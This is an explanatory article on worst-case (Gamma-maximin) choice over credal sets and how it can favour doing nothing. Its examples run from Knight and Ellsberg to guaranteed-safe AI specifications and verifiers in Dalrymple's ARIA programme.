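# Worst-case choice over credal sets and the problem of doing nothing

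## Sets of probabilities and the option of doing nothing

Worst-case choice over credal sets is a decision method for an agent that cannot assign exact probabilities to the results of its actions. The agent holds a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single distribution. It calculates the expected value of each action under every distribution in the set, then chooses the action whose lowest expected value is highest. Economists and statisticians have long studied this rule under several names, including Gamma-maximin, and some AI safety researchers have taken it up because they want guarantees that hold despite errors in an agent's model of the world.

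When the set of probabilities is wide, worst-case choice tends to favor doing nothing, because almost any useful action turns out badly under some distribution in the set, while doing nothing often has the same value under all of them. How often this happens, and whether it is a fault or good sense, depends on how wide the set is, how much is lost by doing nothing, and which decision rule is used.

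### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished two ways of not knowing what will happen. In one of his examples, some bottles in a champagne cellar burst every year. Nobody can tell which ones will burst, but the proportion hardly changes, so the producer treats the loss as a fixed cost and passes it on to the customer. Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases like this. Suppose the same producer is deciding whether to launch a new kind of sparkling wine. There is no long run of similar launches to count, so the producer has only an opinion about what drinkers will want. Knight called this "uncertainty", because the situation is so nearly unique that no one can group it with others and calculate a frequency.

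Later writers speak of Knightian uncertainty when no single probability distribution is justified, and they draw a stronger conclusion from it than Knight did. He thought that lacking such a distribution made no practical difference to a single, isolated decision. He argued that someone who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls would have to bet as though the chances were equal. Many defenders of exact probabilities would still say roughly the same, that one should pick the most reasonable number and act on it.

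When an agent knows only a range of probabilities, picking a single number from it can determine the decision. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes 2007) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.28 and 0.7. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, another pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a hedge pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The bet on tails has the highest expected payoff if the chance of heads is below 0.4, the hedge if it is between 0.4 and two thirds, and the bet on heads if it is above two thirds. Each bet is best somewhere in the known range, so an agent who settles on one number is in effect choosing the bet arbitrarily. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, made the same complaint in general terms. He said that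 an exact probability may be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the evidence, even for someone who has thought about it very clearly.

### Credal sets, lower expectations and upper expectations

The alternative is to keep every distribution that the evidence allows. A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that represents what an agent believes. "Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of any two distributions in it, and "closed" means that it includes its boundary. With only two states of the world, a credal set is an interval of probabilities that includes its endpoints, such as Troffaes's interval from 0.28 to 0.7.

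An action's expected utility under one distribution is the sum of its utilities in the different states, each multiplied by the probability of that state. Over a credal set $C$ there is a range of such sums, and the two ends of the range have names. The lower expectation of an action $a$ with utility $u_a$ is

$$\underline{E}(a) = \min_{p \in C} E_p[u_a],$$

and the upper expectation $\overline{E}(a)$ is the corresponding maximum.

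Suppose that launching the new wine is worth 10 to the champagne producer if drinkers like it and −5 if they do not. If $p$ is the probability that they like it, the expected utility of the launch is $10p - 5(1-p) = 15p - 5$. Suppose the evidence places $p$ between 0.4 and 0.6. Expected utility increases with $p$, so the lower expectation is 1, at $p = 0.4$, and the upper expectation is 4, at $p = 0.6$. The calculation is longer in problems with more states, but Troffaes notes that when the states and the constraints on the probabilities are finite in number, it is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

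Lower expectations can also explain some choices that no exact probability can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an urn, due to Daniel Ellsberg, with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference implies that red is more probable than blue, and the second implies the reverse. In a credal set for this urn, the probability of red is exactly 1/3, while that of blue can be anything from 0 to 2/3. If a winning bet pays 1, the lower expectations are 1/3 for red against 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" against 1/3 for "not blue", which matches both preferences.

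This pattern supports credal sets less than it seems to. Some experiments have found it less often than its fame would lead one to expect. The same article reports an objection from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who attribute the pattern to a habit of suspicion, because a person who offers a bet may well know something about the urn.

### Three kinds of credal set

An interval of probabilities is the most direct way to write down partial knowledge, and it suits cases where the evidence gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of an event.

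A second construction, epsilon-contamination, starts from a best guess. The agent takes a distribution $p_0$, gives it weight $1-\varepsilon$, and mixes it with any distribution $q$ whatsoever, which gets the remaining weight $\varepsilon$:

$$C = \{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_0 + \varepsilon\, q : q \text{ any distribution}\}.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is roughly the share of belief that the agent holds back in case the best guess is wrong. Because $q$ can put all its weight on the worst state, the lower expectation has a simple form:

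$$\underline{E}(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,E_{p_0}[u_a] + \varepsilon \min_s u_a(s),$$

where $s$ runs over the states. If the producer's best guess is that the wine has an even chance, the launch has an expected utility of 2.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$ the lower expectation is $0.6 \times 2.5 + 0.4 \times (-5) = -0.5$.

The largest credal set is the vacuous set, which contains every distribution and represents complete ignorance. The lower expectation of an action is then its utility in the worst state, so probabilities have no effect on it.

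| What the producer believes about $p$ | Range of $p$ | Lower expectation of launching | Upper expectation of launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distribution | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Interval | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1 | 4 |
| Epsilon-contamination, $\varepsilon = 0.4$ | 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| Vacuous set | 0 to 1 | −5 | 10 |

With two states, any interval can be rewritten as a contamination set and vice versa. With three or more states, some sets of probabilities cannot be written as contamination sets. Ellsberg's urn is an example, because it fixes the probability of red exactly but not those of blue and yellow, whereas contamination loosens the probability of every event by the same amount $\varepsilon$, apart from events that are certain or impossible from the start. An agent that knows some probabilities precisely but describes its beliefs by contamination therefore discards knowledge and makes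 its worst cases worse than they need to be.

### Policies and world models

An AI system usually faces a long series of choices, so the expectations above are calculated for whole policies. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does after each possible history of observations. To calculate these expectations, the agent needs a world model, a mathematical description of how its outputs affect its environment. In a common formulation, which the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) also uses, the environment has a hidden state, and a transition process specifies the probability of the next state given the current state and action. The survey distinguishes randomness in the environment from uncertainty about the model.

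Some AI safety researchers want a world model to contain sets of distributions because parts of the world are hard to model exactly. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and open to inspection. They suggest that the model specify a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the safety check cover all of them. The *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents a theory of learning agents built on a generalisation of credal sets. It starts from the premise that the world contains the agent and much else, so no hypothesis simple enough for the agent to compute will describe the world perfectly.

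In a simple example, Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that a world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. A policy that provably meets its safety requirement in the model over $n$ steps should meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For a single step, this bound equals the lower probability from a contamination set, because the agent assumes nothing about what happens when the model is wrong. The bound weakens quickly. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, it falls to about 0.37 after a thousand steps.

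### The null action

The null action is the option of doing nothing. Unless stated otherwise, its utility is 0 in every state, so its lower and upper expectations are both 0 for any credal set. In the table, launching the wine beats the null action on lower expectation in the first two rows and loses to it in the last two, although the wine itself is unchanged.

Setting the utility of doing nothing to 0 in every state is a substantial assumption, because the value of doing nothing often varies from state to state. The choice of 0 over another constant doesn't matter, since adding the same number to the utility of every action in every state leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose that, if drinkers want the new wine, they also desert the old one, and a producer who does nothing loses 8. Under the vacuous set, the worst result of doing nothing is now −8 and the worst result of launching is −5,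 so worst-case choice favours the launch.

One can bring the value of doing nothing back to zero by subtracting its payoff from every action's payoff in each state. Launching is then worth 10 − (−8) = 18 if drinkers like the wine and −5 if they do not, while doing nothing is worth 0 either way, so worst-case choice favours doing nothing. The first calculation used the same facts but favoured launching, because it compared the worst outcome of launching, when drinkers dislike the wine, with the worst outcome of doing nothing, when they like it. After the subtraction, the loss of 8 from doing nothing only raises the payoff of launching when drinkers like the wine, which does not affect the worst case for launching.

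Researchers choose this kind of baseline on purpose. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency runs a programme on mathematical safety guarantees. Its earlier plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), gives a sample requirement that limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. The May 2026 version (Ammann, 2026) keeps the comparison with a "do-nothing counterfactual". This seems reasonable for assigning blame to a machine, but that particular limit doesn't cover harm the machine could have prevented and did not.

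### Three meanings of decision paralysis

People who say that worst-case reasoning paralyses an agent may mean quite different things, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

They may mean that the rule requires the null action. This is the typical danger of choosing by lower expectation. Troffaes observes that this rule usually selects a single option even under complete ignorance, so the complaint is about which option it selects. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the producer must not launch the wine, even though the launch has an expected utility of 2.5 under the best guess.

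Or they may mean that the rule permits everything and so gives no guidance. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the point that maximising expected value is not well defined when probabilities are imprecise. One natural replacement, maximality, prefers one action to another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the expected utility of the launch ranges from −0.5 to 5.5. Because this range has values on both sides of zero, maximality permits the producer either to launch or not. The two options are not tied, since any small advantage would break a tie. Adding 0.1 to the value of the launch in both states only shifts the range to −0.4 to 5.6, and both options are still permitted.

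The remaining complaint is that no action can be certified as safe. Here a separate procedure, the verifier, checks each action against a safety specification, which is a formal statement of acceptable effects, and the agent does not rank actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) treats harm as an event that either happens or does not, and studies conservative bounds on its probability. With a credal set, the cautious test is whether the highest probability of harm in the set stays below a limit. Under epsilon-contamination, this highest probability is at least $\varepsilon$ for any action that could conceivably lead to harm. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and the limit is 0.01, every such action fails, however safe it looks on the best guess. Doing nothing also fails if the specification counts harm that occurs while the system is idle.

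Dalrymple's plan calls for a backup policy, with stronger guarantees and lower performance, to take over when verification of the main policy fails. If the only backup is to do nothing, a failed verification leads to the same inaction that a worst-case ranking would have required.

Being less careful would easily resolve all of these complaints, but it would also let more harmful actions through. For example, a rule that permits every action never requires the agent to do nothing, and a verifier with a generous enough limit will certify almost anything. A fair comparison of decision rules therefore has to measure how often each one requires the null action, how often it leaves the agent without guidance, how often it finds nothing to certify, and how many harmful actions it permits.

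## When worst-case choice prefers doing nothing

### Gamma-maximin and its axioms

Gamma-maximin is the rule that forbade the champagne producer to launch the new wine. Given a set of actions $A$ and a credal set $C$, it chooses an action that attains

$$\max_{a \in A}\ \min_{p \in C}\ E_p[u_a].$$

Troffaes describes the rule as a game against nature. The agent picks an action, and an imaginary opponent then picks the distribution in $C$ that minimizes the expected gain. The opponent can choose only the distribution, not the outcome, so it can't make a coin land tails if every distribution in $C$ gives the coin an even chance of heads.

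The main motive for the rule came from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). He argued that reasonable people sometimes depart from the standard axioms of rational choice deliberately and in an orderly way. Besides the urn with three colours, he described a pair of urns, each with 100 balls that are either red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, and people are told nothing about the mixture in urn B. A winning bet on the colour of a drawn ball pays $100. People typically don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability fits these choices either, because red and black in urn B would each need a probability below one half.

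The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler explain the pattern in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986 working paper, journal version 1989) by supposing that people compare lower expectations. If the chance of drawing black from urn B lies anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the lower expectation of a bet on either colour is $40, compared with $50 for urn A.

They then asked which general conditions on a person's preferences are equivalent to using this rule. Their conditions concern "acts", which assign a lottery over outcomes to each state of the world. Mixing two acts half and half means tossing a fair coin between their lotteries in every state.

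Most of the conditions are standard. The agent can compare any two acts, its preferences are transitive, and they contain no sudden jumps. An act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall, and the agent prefers at least one act to another. Even these conditions are disputable, and the economist Truman Bewley built a rival theory by dropping the requirement that the agent can compare any two acts.

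The distinctive condition, uncertainty aversion, requires an agent that is indifferent between two acts to like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, if you toss a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or on black from urn B, your chance of winning is exactly one half, whatever the urn contains. The mixture hedges against uncertainty about the urn, so it is as good as a bet on urn A.

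Valuing that hedge violates the classical independence axiom. Under the axiom, if you prefer one act to another, you must keep that preference when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third act. If you are indifferent between red and black, you must then also be indifferent between red and the coin toss. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore weaken the axiom so that it applies only when the third act is constant, meaning it gives the same lottery in every state. Mixing in a constant act provides no hedge, so it gives you no reason to change your preference.

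Their theorem shows that an agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if the agent ranks acts by lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of distributions. Unless the agent is indifferent between all acts, its preferences determine the set uniquely. The proof shows that the value of a mixture of acts is never below the average of their values, and that adding a constant to every payoff raises an act's value by that constant. A function with these properties is the minimum of a family of linear functions, each of which is the expectation under some probability distribution.

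The theorem does not specify how wide the set should be. An agent with a single distribution satisfies all the axioms, and so does an agent with the vacuous set, so accepting the axioms does not commit anyone to inaction. But because the null action is a constant act, the weakened independence axiom implies that mixing a rejected action with inaction never makes it acceptable. If the producer prefers doing nothing to launching the wine, he must also prefer doing nothing to tossing a coin between the two.

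### How much uncertainty stops an action

Since the null action has a lower expectation of 0, Gamma-maximin acts only if some action has a lower expectation above 0. (At exactly 0 the agent is indifferent.) For epsilon-contamination the condition takes a simple form. Let $m$ be the action's expected utility under the best guess, and let $L$ be the size of its worst possible loss. The lower expectation is $(1-\varepsilon)m - \varepsilon L$, which is positive only if

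$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{m+L}.$$

For the wine, $m$ is 2.5 and $L$ is 5, so the producer may launch only if $\varepsilon$ is below one third. When the worst loss is large compared with the expected gain, the agent has to trust its best guess almost completely:

| Worst loss $L$, with $m = 1$ | Largest $\varepsilon$ that still permits action | Lower expectation at $\varepsilon = 1\%$ |
|---|---|---|
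| 10 | about 9.1% | 0.89 |
| 100 | about 0.99% | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | about 0.1% | −9.01 |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of $L$ to $m$, so halving the size of a venture doesn't change it. The best-guess probability of the worst state affects the threshold only through its small effect on $m$. If a modeller adds a new disaster to the list of possible states and gives it a best-guess probability of zero, $m$ stays the same but $L$ may rise a hundredfold.

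An ordinary expected-utility maximiser who gave the disaster an extra 1% would reach the same verdict on a single action, since a 1% chance of losing 100 is a good reason to turn down an expected gain of 1. Whether the refusal is reasonable therefore depends on whether the evidence leaves a 1% chance open. An agent with a single distribution can judge the disaster far less likely than that, but an agent with a contamination set is committed to giving any disaster a weight of up to $\varepsilon$, however far-fetched.

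When more actions are available, the rule often switches to a smaller venture as $\varepsilon$ rises, before it switches to doing nothing. Suppose the producer can also try the wine in one town, which is worth 2 if drinkers like it and only −0.5 if they do not, because he can stop quickly. The trial has an expected utility of 0.75 and a worst loss of 0.5, so its threshold is 60%. Gamma-maximin launches the wine if $\varepsilon$ is below 28%, runs the trial between 28% and 60%, and does nothing above 60%. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, it therefore selects the trial, whereas it selected doing nothing when the full launch was the only alternative.

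Combining actions can also help, even when worst-case choice rejects each one alone. In the coin example from Troffaes, where the chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7, one option pays 2.35 for certain. The hedge, which pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, has a worst-case expected payoff of 2.28, and the other bets do worse, so Gamma-maximin selects the certain 2.35. If we subtract 2.35 from every payoff, that option becomes the null action. But whatever the chance of heads, some other bet has an expected payoff of at least 2.4. An agent can also take the hedge with probability 4/5 and the bet on tails, which pays 4 on tails and 0 on heads, with probability 1/5. Its expected payoff is then 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, which is more than the certain 2.35.

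This works in general. By the minimax theorem of game theory, if the agent can randomise over a finite list of actions, its best lower expectation equals

$$\min_{p \in C}\ \max_{a \in A}\ E_p[u_a].$$

The right-hand side is positive unless some distribution in the set makes the null action at least as good as every other action. A randomising agent therefore has to stay idle only if its credal set contains such a distribution. Wide sets often contain one, but a designer can check for it before blaming the rule for the agent's inaction.

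Under the vacuous set, Gamma-maximin becomes plain maximin, which ranks actions by their worst outcome. Any possible loss, however small or unlikely, makes an action worse than doing nothing, even if the action yields a large gain in every other state.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

These thresholds all assume that doing nothing is worth 0 in every state. In the example below, a doctor doesn't know whether a patient has a serious infection. The numbers are invented and measure how well the patient does.

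| | Infection | No infection |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | −100 | 0 |
| Treat | −10 | −5 |

If $p$ is the probability of infection, waiting has an expected utility of $-100p$ and treatment has $-5-5p$. Treatment is better once $p$ exceeds 1/19, or about 5.3%. If the doctor's best guess is 3%, waiting has an expected utility of −3 and treatment −5.15, so a doctor who trusts that guess will wait.

In the doctor's case, greater uncertainty moves Gamma-maximin from inaction to action. If the doctor uses a contamination set, both options are at their worst when infection is most likely, and the highest probability of infection in the set is $0.03 + 0.97\varepsilon$. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 2.3%, this probability passes 1/19 and the rule requires treatment. It still requires treatment under the vacuous set, because the worst outcome is −10 with treatment and −100 without it.

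Subtracting the payoff of doing nothing in each state reverses the rule's choice, as it did for the wine producer. Treatment is then worth 90 with an infection and −5 without one. The lowest probability of infection in the set is never above 3%, so the lower expectation of treatment is at most −2.15, and the rule forbids treatment for every value of $\varepsilon$.

Under the vacuous set, the rule also stops preferring treatment if the drug could, in some rare case, kill the patient. That death is also worth −100, so both options have the same worst outcome. The rule can prefer treatment again only if the credal set contains some information about whether death is more likely with or without the drug.

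So Gamma-maximin does not always favour doing nothing. Its choice depends on what inaction is worth in the bad states, how wide the credal set is, and how large the worst loss is compared with the expected gain.

### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi 1975), a review of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, is the best-known attack on worst-case reasoning. Harsanyi, an economist, imagines someone in New York with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of going is death, so maximin requires taking the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is. By the same reasoning, he adds, nobody could ever cross a street or drive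 over a bridge.

Harsanyi thinks the underlying fault of maximin is a failure of continuity. As the probability of a crash shrinks towards zero, a sensible person's decision should change at some point, but under maximin it stays the same however small the probability becomes. He accepts that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only where they are about as good as those reached by maximising expected utility.

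Harsanyi's example depends on his explicit assumption that the chance of dying soon from anything other than a plane crash is zero, which makes staying in New York safe. Without that assumption, the worst outcome in either city is death, and maximin no longer favours New York.

A better reply is that Gamma-maximin evaluates each act by the worst distribution in a set, and that distribution need not put all its weight on the worst outcome. Let the New York job be worth 0, the Chicago job 1, and death −100,000. Suppose accident records justify a credal set in which the probability of a crash is at most one in a million. The lower expectation of flying is then about 0.9, so Gamma-maximin favours the Chicago job. The rule also meets Harsanyi's demand for continuity, since the lower expectation rises smoothly towards 1 as the upper bound on the probability of a crash falls.

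How well this reply works depends on how the agent builds its set. Suppose the traveller ignores the accident records and mixes a best guess with any distribution at all, giving the latter a weight of $\varepsilon = 1\%$. The lower expectation of flying is then about −999, and the traveller would fly only if $\varepsilon$ were below roughly one in 100,000. A contamination set wide enough to cover serious modelling errors therefore brings back most of Harsanyi's objection, because it widens the range of even those probabilities that the evidence has narrowly constrained.

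### Maximin in regulation

Harsanyi's traveller has accident statistics, but regulators may have no comparable data. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) considers such regulators and defends maximin against a common version of Harsanyi's complaint, that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes probabilities are available, which they are not under pure Knightian uncertainty.

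Sunstein's own doubts about maximin concern the benefits it gives up. Rawls recommended the rule only in special circumstances, where probabilities are unreliable, the alternatives have outcomes one can hardly accept, and the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Sunstein finds that this last condition rarely holds in disputed areas of policy. Eliminating the worst case for artificial intelligence would also mean giving up very large gains in health and wealth, and eliminating it for every pandemic risk might mean ordering people to stay at home indefinitely. In one of his examples, a new technology would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin requires banning it, even if the loss would hardly affect the country.

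Gamma-maximin can often avoid this result with very little evidence. If those are the only two outcomes, allowing the technology has a positive lower expectation as long as every distribution in the set gives the good outcome a probability of at least about 0.5%. Sunstein thinks that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare and that regulators can usually put bounds on a probability. The vacuous set would therefore misdescribe what regulators know in most of the cases that worry him.

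Sunstein has another example that bounds on probabilities don't resolve so easily. A society faces 10, 20 or even 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, as well as many lesser disasters, some of them 90% likely. Each can be prevented at a high cost. Sunstein warns that maximin would have the society spend heavily on each catastrophe, and that preventing even one might leave nothing for the likely disasters. But maximin should be used to rank whole budgets rather than single hazards. If the society can afford to prevent only one catastrophe out of ten, every budget has a catastrophe as its worst case, and when the catastrophes are equally bad, maximin gives no reason to prefer spending on one of them. It avoids the ruinous spending Sunstein warns about only because it gives no guidance.

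Where the evidence gives no useful bounds, Sunstein's objection still applies. He proposes roughly comparing how bad the worst case is with how much one gives up to avoid it. Minimax regret formalizes part of this comparison by counting a missed benefit as a loss. Sunstein doesn't reject maximin outright. He thinks strong precautions are reasonable against a catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. But doing nothing can itself be one of the dangerous options, as it is for the doctor's patient. Sunstein points out that delay can cause many deaths, as in the coronavirus pandemic.

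### Soares and the Game of Drawers

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, makes almost the opposite complaint, that the rule is not reliably cautious. In the forum post *Knightian uncertainty*, Soares (2014) describes a game with two boxes. The player faces one box, without knowing which, and must choose drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,300 (average $3) | gain $2 |
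| Box 2 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,500 (average $5) | gain $10 |

If the player has Knightian uncertainty about the box but knows the odds inside it, the lower expectation is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B. A player who follows Gamma-maximin therefore picks drawer A and loses $1,000 in 99 games out of 100. Soares concludes that an agent using the rule plays defensively against one arbitrary part of its uncertainty and gambles freely with the rest.

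Soares is right that the rule offers no special protection against known odds. But the example treats dollars as utilities, which he argues elsewhere in the same post is a mistake. An expected-value maximiser who did the same and was 90% sure of facing Box 1 would also choose drawer A. He thinks caution belongs in the conversion from money to utility, where a ruinous loss should count for more than its dollar value. A Gamma-maximin agent can make the same conversion, since Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem gives it a utility function as well as a set of distributions. With even modest aversion to losing $1,000, it chooses drawer B.

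Soares also objects that declining a bet is a choice, with consequences that the agent has to weigh like any others. Under gamma-maximin the agent does weigh them, by computing a lower expectation for inaction, as for every other option. Inaction has an advantage only if its value really is the same in every state.

His most striking example is a tennis match that is already over. The agent doesn't know who won, and its credal set allows any probability from 0 to 1 that a given player won. Someone offers odds of a billion to one on whichever player the agent chooses. The lower expectation of a bet on either player is the loss of the stake, so Soares says the agent refuses.

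That is correct if the agent can only name a player. If it can toss a fair coin to choose one, its chance of winning is one half under every distribution in the set, and the lower expectation of a one-dollar bet is about half a billion dollars. The same hedge makes a coin toss between red and black worth as much as a bet on Ellsberg's known urn. But the agent must commit to the bet before the toss. If it recalculates after the coin has picked a player, the bet on that player has a lower expectation of minus one dollar, and the agent would back out.

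## Safety specifications in guaranteed-safe AI that doing nothing satisfies

In guaranteed-safe AI, engineers use worst-case reasoning to decide whether a system may run at all. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They want AI developers to give similar numerical evidence of safety, because testing can reveal a fault but can't show that none remain. Although OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

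Doing nothing is often the easiest way to meet a numerical limit on harm. An idle system may or may not pass, and so may a useful one, depending on how engineers write the limit and how wide a range of possibilities they check it against.

### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three components. The world model takes the current state and an action and returns either a single probability distribution over what happens next or a credal set of them. The safety specification gives each policy a number between 0 and 1 relative to that model, such as the probability that the policy injures somebody. The verifier is an algorithm that calculates or estimates this number. A system counts as guaranteed safe if the number lies within a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society choose that range through collective deliberation.

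With a credal set, a guarantee has to rest on the highest probability of injury that any distribution in the set assigns. In his programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple aims to keep the probability of unsafe behaviour below a limit for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. He assigns no probabilities to the members, so a policy fails if it exceeds the limit under even one.

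A safety specification also differs from an ordinary objective because it must be possible to satisfy completely. An agent that maximises an unbounded score always has a reason to raise it further, and Dalrymple and colleagues want to remove that incentive. But a specification that only limits harm doesn't measure usefulness, so the verifier accepts any policy that meets the limit, whether it is idle or productive.

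They also ask that the world model cover every future effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. Extra possibilities can make a safe policy look dangerous, but not the reverse.

### Human behaviour and all possible worlds

Dalrymple and colleagues would list a set of possible behaviours for each person and have the verifier check all of them. This set is the clearest case of deliberate over-inclusion. They prefer it to a highly accurate model of people partly because such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

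A robot that carries linen along a hospital corridor might have to pass a safety check against every human behaviour in a set. If the set contains only walking, stopping and turning around, the robot can pass by moving slowly and keeping its distance. If it also contains diving under the wheels, the robot may be unable to move near anyone without failing. The behaviours have no probabilities, so the dive counts as much as an ordinary step. Someone therefore has to decide which behaviours to leave out, and this decision largely determines whether the robot can do its job.

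The same choice arises for the rest of the environment. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would give if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people have made |
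| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 5 resembles the vacuous credal set, and it works well for some properties, such as a program never outputting a secret key, which can be proved whatever happens outside the computer. But whether an output is harmful depends on what it causes. If every possible world counts, there is one in which a seemingly harmless message sets off an explosion, and another in which silence does. A specification that forbids all harm therefore rules out every policy, including doing nothing. If it forbids only harm beyond what would have happened anyway, doing nothing is allowed, but nearly every other policy is still ruled out.

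The levels are ranked by safety, not usefulness, so this doesn't make level 5 a mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a single system to mix levels. They suggest level 5 for sensors but rule out that degree of rigour for social phenomena. In a later edition of his thesis, Dalrymple targeted levels 2 to 4 for ARIA's world models.

He does not want to replace all these sets with probabilities because, he writes, some spaces of possibilities have no natural probability measure, not even one that would define "uniform". He therefore wants models that combine probabilities with unweighted possibilities, and one of the structures he considers comes from infra-Bayesianism.

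### Worst case as objective and as constraint

People often describe both Gamma-maximin and guaranteed-safe AI as planning for the worst case, but they use the worst case for different purposes. A Gamma-maximin agent maximises its worst expected utility. A designer of a guaranteed-safe system can instead maximise some measure of performance $R$ among the policies $\pi$ that meet a limit $\delta$ on harm:

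$$\max_{\pi}\ R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{p \in C} P_p(\text{harm under } \pi) \le \delta.$$

Performance need not be judged by the worst case. In the later edition, Dalrymple calls for policies that have safety guarantees and also perform well in typical situations, so the worst-case standard applies only to safety.

In the following example, with invented numbers, a delivery drone might break a window and a chemical plant's controller might cause an explosion. Running either one is worth 1 if nothing goes wrong, doing nothing is worth 0, and the limit on harm is 1%.

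| | Highest probability of harm | Loss if harm occurs | Lower expectation | Worst case as objective | Worst case as constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 2% | 10 | 0.78 | Fly | Stay idle |
| Plant controller | 0.5% | 1,000 | −4.0 | Stay idle | Run |

Gamma-maximin rejects the plant controller because the possible loss is too large compared with the gain, as in the threshold $m/(m+L)$ for contamination sets. The constraint doesn't include that comparison, so the drone would still fail if each delivery were worth a million, and the plant controller would still pass if an explosion were a thousand times worse. The same limit applies to explosions and broken windows unless a designer sets a stricter one for graver harms, which partly repairs the problem.

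Either method can therefore lead to inaction, but the remedies differ. Making the drone more profitable raises its lower expectation but doesn't help it get certified. To get it certified, the engineer has to lower the highest probability of harm, either by building a safer drone or by finding evidence that narrows the credal set.

A designer can also exclude inaction directly by requiring a minimum level of task success. Dalrymple's thesis includes plans for specifications of task success as well as safety, and several examples in the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues already include both. In one, an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA must reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, but must also identify and accept those that promise to benefit health. Rejecting every order would therefore violate the specification.

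But it may be impossible to meet both the added requirement and the safety limit. Suppose the screener must accept at least 90% of beneficial orders and reject any order whose highest probability of misuse exceeds the limit. If biologists know too little about 30% of the beneficial orders to bring them under the limit, the screener can accept at most 70% of beneficial orders, so no policy can be certified. Under the safety limit alone, a screener that rejects every order could be certified.

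That finding is usually more helpful to an engineer, because it shows that the requirements conflict given current knowledge. But it doesn't make anyone safer by itself. Without a certified screener, a company may go on checking orders by hand or buy an uncertified AI system. Dalrymple recognises this danger, writing that a system's safety "does not matter" unless people will accept it in place of less safe alternatives. In his thesis, he hopes that competing developers will agree to use only guaranteed systems during a transition of under 15 years. He thinks they might if those systems deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI, a threshold that an idle system would not meet.

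### The DoNothing specification

In slightly simplified notation, the sample requirement in Dalrymple's thesis that compares an AI controller with doing nothing reads

$$E_{\omega\sim\Omega}\Big[\exists v:\ \text{Harmed}(v, \text{AIController}, \omega)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\text{Harmed}(v, \text{DoNothing}, \omega)\Big] < 10^{-4}.$$

The symbol $\omega$ stands for one way that everything unknown could turn out, including the weather, equipment faults and other people's decisions. For each $\omega$, the engineer runs the world model twice, once with the AI controller and once with a controller that does nothing. The event in brackets occurs if at least one person $v$ is harmed in the first run and unharmed in the second. The expectation is the probability of that event, and it must be below 1 in 10,000.

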